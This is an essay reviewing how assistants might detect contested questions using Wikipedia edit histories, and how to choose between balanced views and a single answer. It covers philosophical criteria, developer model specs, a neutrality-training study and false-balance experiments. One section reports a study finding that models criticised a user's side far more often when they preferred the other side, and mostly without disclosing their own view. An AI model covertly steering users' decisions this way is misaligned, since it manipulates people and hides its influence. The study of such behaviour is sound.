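No published study appears to have given edit-history scores to a current language model to help it recognise contested questions. *HelloFresh* and *WikiSTAR* (2026) come close, but both ask models to judge the edits rather than use them as evidence about a user's question. *HelloFresh* tests models' judgement against what happened to Wikipedia edits, and *WikiSTAR* compares seven models at classifying edits to scientific articles.

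*WPTokens* (2026) provides the data for such a test. It contains the revisions of French Wikipedia's articles up to April 2026 and marks reverts by matching each version with the 15 before it. Researchers could process other language editions in the same way.

A fair test would start with a random sample of real user questions, so that contested ones were as rare as in ordinary use. At DELPHI's estimated base rate, 10,000 questions would include about 270 contested ones, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within about five percentage points. At DELPHI's pace, labelling all 10,000 would take about 1,700 hours. Researchers would need separate labels for public and expert disagreement, and could not take either from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which partly reflects edit wars.

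The same model would then judge every question under several conditions:

- with the question alone;
- with retrieved documents, including the text of the closest Wikipedia article;
- with those documents and the article's M score, its recent growth and the most disputed links;
- with those documents and the scores of a randomly chosen article.

The random scores are needed because any mention of a controversy score might make a model more cautious. If real scores worked no better than random ones, the edit history would not have helped. Researchers should also report results separately for disputes that began after the model's training ended, for settled science that the public disputes, and for trivial edit wars.

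In earlier work on web pages, Jang and colleagues found that the words of Wikipedia articles predicted controversy better than M scores did, which suggests that edit history would add a small gain at best. It is most likely to help with recent disputes that appear on Wikipedia but not yet in the model's training data, though a web search might also find those.

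## Deciding when to give several views and when to give one answer

An assistant that could detect every contested question would still have to decide how to answer each one. People disagree about how old the Earth is, whether the minimum wage should rise and whether abortion should be legal, but an assistant should not treat all three questions alike. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues similarly argued that even if researchers could detect every controversy and every stance on it, someone would still have to decide whether, when and how search engines should show them to users.

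An assistant can get this decision wrong in two ways. It can leave out a serious view, or it can create false balance.

### Three criteria for balance

A developer could have an assistant present several views wherever opinion polls show that the public is divided. The developer wouldn't have to judge who is right, but the assistant would have to present the belief in a young Earth as a rival to the scientific estimate of about 4.5 billion years. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of US adults said that God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so. Gallup didn't ask about the age of the planet, but people who hold this view often believe that the Earth is young too. The assistant might also give a different answer about the Earth's age in a country where few people believed this.

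The criterion works better on abortion. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of US adults said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 36% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. An assistant would therefore present both positions, as it would on raising the minimum wage, which also divides the public. But polls don't help with questions that only specialists debate, such as how to interpret quantum mechanics.

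In a 2008 article, the philosopher of education Michael Hand defended a different criterion for what teachers should present as controversial. His *epistemic criterion*, which builds on earlier work by Robert Dearden, counts a question as controversial only if people can hold conflicting answers to it without going against reason. If evidence and argument settle a question, teachers should teach the answer as correct, however many people reject it. Hand argued that schools should teach students to think rationally, and that presenting a settled question as open works against this aim.

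Under Hand's criterion, an assistant would give one answer on the age of the Earth but several views on how the minimum wage affects jobs, because well-informed people read the evidence on the minimum wage differently. In 2015 the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of leading economists whether they agreed that gradually raising the US federal minimum to $15 an hour by 2020 would substantially lower employment among low-wage workers. Twenty-six percent of the panel agreed, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain.

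Abortion is a harder case. Informed people reach opposite conclusions from careful arguments about the moral status of the fetus and a woman's right to control her own body, which suggests that an assistant should present both views. But someone who finds one of these arguments decisive could use the same criterion to declare the question settled. Hand applied the criterion this way to another moral question, arguing that teachers should present gay relationships as morally legitimate even though many people disagreed.

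Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith objected in 2014 that Hand's criterion gives teachers too little guidance. They recommended "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher endorses an answer but also explains the opposing arguments and lets students challenge it. The lack of guidance is a bigger problem for an assistant than for a teacher, because a model's mistaken judgement about what reason settles affects everyone who asks, not just one class. Models' judgements on political and economic questions can also be biased.

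The third criterion is Wikipedia's rule of due weight, which gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. The rule is easy to apply to the age of the Earth. On the minimum wage, it would give space both to studies that find job losses and to studies that find little effect, with more for whichever findings had better support.

On abortion, the share of space each view gets depends on which sources count. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 82% said a first-trimester abortion is morally permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% said it is not. An assistant that treated philosophers as the experts would give one side about six times as much space as the other. The ratio in the Pew survey of the public was less than two to one, although Pew asked about the law rather than morality. An assistant that counted religious authorities as reliable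 sources on morality would get different proportions.

| Question | If the public is divided | If informed, reasonable people differ | In proportion to reliable sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the Earth? | Two sides, which is false balance | One answer | One answer |
| Should the minimum wage rise? | Several views | Several views | Several views, weighted by the research |
| Should abortion be legal? | Several views | Several views, unless one argument seems decisive | Several views, in disputed proportions |

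No criterion works for every question, partly because many questions mix facts and values. Whether the minimum wage should rise depends on how the increase would affect jobs, which economists can study. It also depends on a moral question they cannot settle, whether higher pay for some workers would justify job losses for others. An assistant could weigh sources on the factual part and present the main positions on the moral part.

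### What AI developers instruct

In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also asks Claude to stay accurate on politically sensitive topics, use neutral terms where possible and generally not volunteer political opinions. Companies that build products with Claude can change some of these defaults.

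The passage doesn't specify whose consensus matters. Geologists agree about the age of the Earth and the US public does not, so Claude has to infer that an empirical consensus means agreement among experts. It is much less clear who the experts would be on moral questions. Anthropic adds that what people consider appropriate may vary across regions and cultures.

Anthropic has also trained character traits into its models since early 2024. One trait, similar to Hand's criterion, is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues that the model believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement. The model therefore has to decide which disagreements are reasonable.

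OpenAI (2025) gave more detailed rules in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should clearly call wrong. Where there are several perspectives, it should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

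How widely a view is accepted can conflict with the evidence for it. Many US adults believe in a young Earth, for which there is no good scientific evidence, but OpenAI's rule for factual questions resolves that case. Evidence cannot settle the moral disagreement over abortion, so the attention each view gets depends mainly on how widely it is accepted. OpenAI does not specify which population's acceptance counts.

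OpenAI's examples treat unnecessary balance as an error too. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes, and calling the question complex breaks the rules. If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should say yes without adding a lecture on the nation's failings, even though some people criticise the holiday. But if a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model should give arguments for and against.

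OpenAI published a rewritten Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the new document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new and old versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

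Neither Anthropic's guidance on balance nor the October 2025 version of OpenAI's explains how a model should find out whether a question is contested, and neither mentions Wikipedia's edit histories.

Both companies also test their models for political bias. According to a summary by the website Plushcap, Anthropic gives a model pairs of prompts that approach a political topic from opposing sides, then measures how even-handed the answers are, whether they acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic wants competing viewpoints covered in equal depth, and that the company publicised this aim while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

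Equal depth differs from OpenAI's proportionate attention. A model that defended both sides of a pair of prompts equally well would look even-handed even if one side relied on a refuted claim. The test is therefore useful only for topics that someone has already judged to deserve balance.

The scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

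The October 2025 news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that OpenAI's evaluation checks whether models express political opinions as their own, amplify a user's emotional political language or cover a contested topic from one side. The article criticises OpenAI for never defining bias. Someone also has to decide which topics are contested before the evaluation can be used, because covering one side of a settled question is often correct.

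### Google's 300 answers

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) at Google had to make that decision when they trained a model to give neutral answers, as described in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Four writers produced 300 answers to questions on 89 sensitive topics, some of them deliberately biased so that a model could learn from bad examples as well as good ones. At least three annotators rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5.

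The researchers picked the topics by hand from two existing lists of controversial issues. They excluded topics with a scientific consensus and those that questioned anyone's dignity. Each remaining topic had to involve an ethical dilemma, have no clear answer and divide significant parts of the population. They also excluded arguments about sports teams and bands, a rule that would have removed many of the football clubs that rank highly by M score. They took a US perspective, citing gun control as an issue that is divisive in the United States but not in Europe.

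The final list includes abortion, the minimum wage and the teaching of creationism in schools. An answer about teaching creationism can describe several positions, because what schools should teach is partly a question of values and law. But presenting creationism and evolution as equally well-supported science would be false balance.

Hoffmann and colleagues based their standard on Wikipedia's neutrality policy but, unlike the policy, did not rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. They allowed a widespread moral position to appear on equal ground with peer-reviewed studies because they wanted to reduce polarisation by helping readers understand why people hold different views. Equal treatment is reasonable for abortion, since studies cannot determine the moral status of a fetus. It is riskier for the minimum wage, because the view that any full-time job should pay enough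 to live on is a moral position, but a claim that higher wages never lead to job losses needs evidence.

The team trained Google's PaLM 2, a model from 2023, in two steps. They first adjusted a small set of added parameters using the 132 best answers. They then used all 300 ratings to train a program that scores answers, and trained the model to produce answers with higher scores. To test the result, they put ten differently worded questions to the model on each of the 89 topics and on 30 new ones. These were the results on the new topics:

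| Version of the model | Neutral answers | Answers with supporting details | Oversimplified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 43% | 55% | 27% |
| With an instruction to be neutral | 80% | 31% | 57% |
| Also trained on the best answers | 98% | 66% | 31% |
| Also trained with the ratings | 99% | 86% | 9% |

A short instruction almost doubled the share of neutral answers, but it made them vaguer and simpler. Training on the best answers corrected much of this, and training on the ratings made the answers even more detailed. The model did as well on the new topics as on the familiar ones.

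The last gain in neutrality, from 98% to 99%, is only five answers out of 300. Another model, Gemini 1.5, graded the answers and had mislabelled 5% of the human-rated examples, so a difference this small means little. The improvement in detail is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

The test has a bigger limitation for an assistant that must choose between giving one answer and several, because every question was about a topic the researchers considered controversial. A model that had learned to present two sides of everything would have scored just as well. The researchers did not measure how the trained model answered questions on which there is a scientific consensus.

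The training may also have made the model worse at following requests. In one test question, a user who opposed online anonymity asked for arguments against it. The original model listed only those arguments, but a trained version gave some and then added arguments in favour. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should generally provide a one-sided case when a user asks for one.

### What false balance does to readers

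Experiments with news reports show that false balance can mislead people about what experts think. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only claims against it, one only claims for it, and one covered an unrelated topic. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that this mistaken belief about experts accounted for their lower certainty.

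Derek Koehler (2016) showed participants how many economists agreed and disagreed with various claims. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling which issues economists largely agreed on and which they did not, even though they had seen the numbers.

An assistant could easily make the same mistake as the balanced articles. If it gave one paragraph to the scientific view of vaccines and another to the opposing view, a sentence about the consensus might not undo the impression that experts are evenly split. It is safer to answer the question, say who disagrees, and explain their case only if the user asks.

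Neither experiment involved a chatbot. The effect might be smaller with an assistant, because users can ask follow-up questions, or larger, because they might trust its answers more than a news report.

### What happens when models advise

The evidence on leaving views out is more mixed. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues cite research in which exposure to different viewpoints made people less likely to adopt polarised views and more tolerant of those who disagreed. But they also cite a study in which researchers told people how one-sided their reading was and found only a small effect on what they read next.

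Besides leaving a view out, an assistant may favour one side as it gives advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose between two answers six times per question to find out which side it preferred.

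In new conversations, they then asked the model to argue for each side, to discuss the question with someone who leaned towards one side, and to advise a user who faced the decision and had a similar leaning. Two other models scored every reply from −4 to 4. A positive score meant that the reply supported the side the tested model had chosen. The researchers combined the scores for the two versions of each request:

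m = (a + b) / 2

d = (a − b) / 2

Here a is the score when the user favours the model's side, and b is the score when the user favours the other side. The influence of the model's preference is m, and the influence of the user's is d. In an invented example, a model that prefers cancelling student debt scores 3 with a user who agrees and −1 with a user who disagrees. Then m is 1 and d is 2, so both preferences affect the reply, but the user's has more influence.

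When users asked the models to argue for a side, d averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4 and m was close to zero, so all six models could defend either side almost equally well. When users wanted help thinking a question through, the models followed the user's leaning less and favoured their own side, some much more than others.

| Model | Typical behaviour on public policy | Replies that criticised the user's side | Critical replies that disclosed the model's own view |
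|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gave no verdict | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | Favoured its own side | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Followed the user | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Followed the user | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Gave no verdict | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | Followed the user | 13% | 6% |

The last two columns cover all 220 questions, in conversations where the user was not facing the decision personally. Replies criticised the user's side 46% of the time when the model preferred the other side, but only 16% of the time when it agreed with the user. Across the six models, 85% of the critical replies did not mention that the model had its own view.

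The 85% figure may overstate how much was hidden from users. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply but rarely described it as its own opinion, so the researchers counted these verdicts as undisclosed opinions. A user who reads that a plan is a mistake can tell that the reply opposes it. Steering is harder to notice when a reply gives no verdict but lists mostly one side's weaknesses.

The models may have recognised that one side of a question had better arguments, but that can't fully explain the difference between 46% and 16%, because they did not all prefer the same sides. Pradhan and colleagues could examine the internal workings of three models, and in these they also found a signal for whether the model agreed with the user. Qwen's average score fell from 1.29 to −1.76 when they pushed this signal against its preference, so the signal affected the advice. This part of the study did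 not cover Claude, GPT or Grok.

Other limits apply to all six models. Language models did the scoring, without human labels to check their scores against, and the researchers used only one English wording for each type of request.

The study reveals a weakness in tests of even-handedness such as Anthropic's paired prompts. Those prompts are similar to the study's requests to argue for a side, which all six models handled well, yet the same models behaved very differently when they gave advice. A controversy detector would not have solved the problem. All the questions were contested, so a correct label would have changed the advice only if the model also had a rule for using it. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that models disclose when their own position is shaping the advice, but note that disclosure will not remove that position's influence.

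### Four worked decisions

An assistant can use a weak signal for a cheap step even if the signal is too unreliable to determine the answer. Let p be the chance that a flagged question is contested, U the cost of acting when it is not, and O the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting is worthwhile if:

p > U / (U + O)

If giving unnecessary views is as harmful as leaving out necessary ones, an assistant should present several views only when p, the probability that the question is contested, exceeds 50%. At a base rate of 5%, the estimated precision was 21% for the structure classifier and 11% for the M score, so a flag from either would not justify presenting several views. An unnecessary search does much less harm. If failing to search when a question is contested is ten times as harmful as searching unnecessarily, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and a flag from either would justify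 a search. These harm ratios are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones.

An edit-history score could therefore prompt the assistant to look for a dispute. It would then decide how to answer from the type of question and from what the public and experts think:

1. Identify what the user wants, and separate questions of fact from questions of value.
2. On facts, give the experts' answer if they agree. If they do not, describe the competing findings in proportion to their support.
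3. On values, present the main positions if informed people are divided, unless one of them would violate basic rights.
4. When giving one answer, mention a dispute if the user is likely to encounter it or needs to know about it, and state who disagrees.

The fourth step is a middle option between a single answer and full balance. It resembles Warnick and Smith's soft-directive teaching, but an assistant can usually do it in a sentence. Applied to four questions, the steps give these results:

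| Question | Editors | Public | Experts | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans the main cause of global warming? | Bitter edit wars | Divided in the United States | Largely agree | Yes, with a mention of the public dispute |
| Should abortion be legal in the United States? | Edit wars on the general article, but not the US one | Divided | Evidence cannot settle the moral question | Several views |
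| Who owns the Liancourt Rocks? | Many reverts | Few people outside South Korea and Japan have a view | Disagree about which country has the better claim | South Korea administers them, and Japan also claims them |
| Are the results of WWE matches scripted? | Edit wars over wrestling articles | Little serious dispute | Agree | Yes |

The global warming question shows why the score should not determine the answer. Giving several views on every high-scoring subject would create false balance here. Under these steps, the assistant checks expert opinion first and answers yes. The score justifies only a short addition, such as "Scientists largely agree on this, although many members of the public do not."

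The article on abortion in the United States has an M score of zero, which could cause the opposite error, because an assistant that relied on that score alone might give only one side. Considering the type of question and the polls would prevent this, as would using the general abortion article's score instead.

The Liancourt Rocks question is the one most likely to benefit from edit history. If a developer polled people only in the United States, most would probably have no opinion, and the assistant might simply name South Korea as the owner. Conflict in the article's edit history would prompt a search, which would find Japan's claim. The assistant could then say in one sentence that South Korea runs the islets and Japan also claims them. A current model probably knows about a dispute this old, so edit history would help more with a newer dispute.

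For professional wrestling, a high edit-war score would be a false alarm. If a user asked whether the results are scripted, the assistant would search, find no serious disagreement, and answer yes. The search would delay the answer by a few seconds, but if the assistant gave several views based on the score alone, it would wrongly suggest that the matches might be real contests.

If the assistant searched before every answer, the score would probably not change any of the four results, because the assistant would find the relevant disputes by searching. Edit history matters mainly when an assistant has to decide whether to search.
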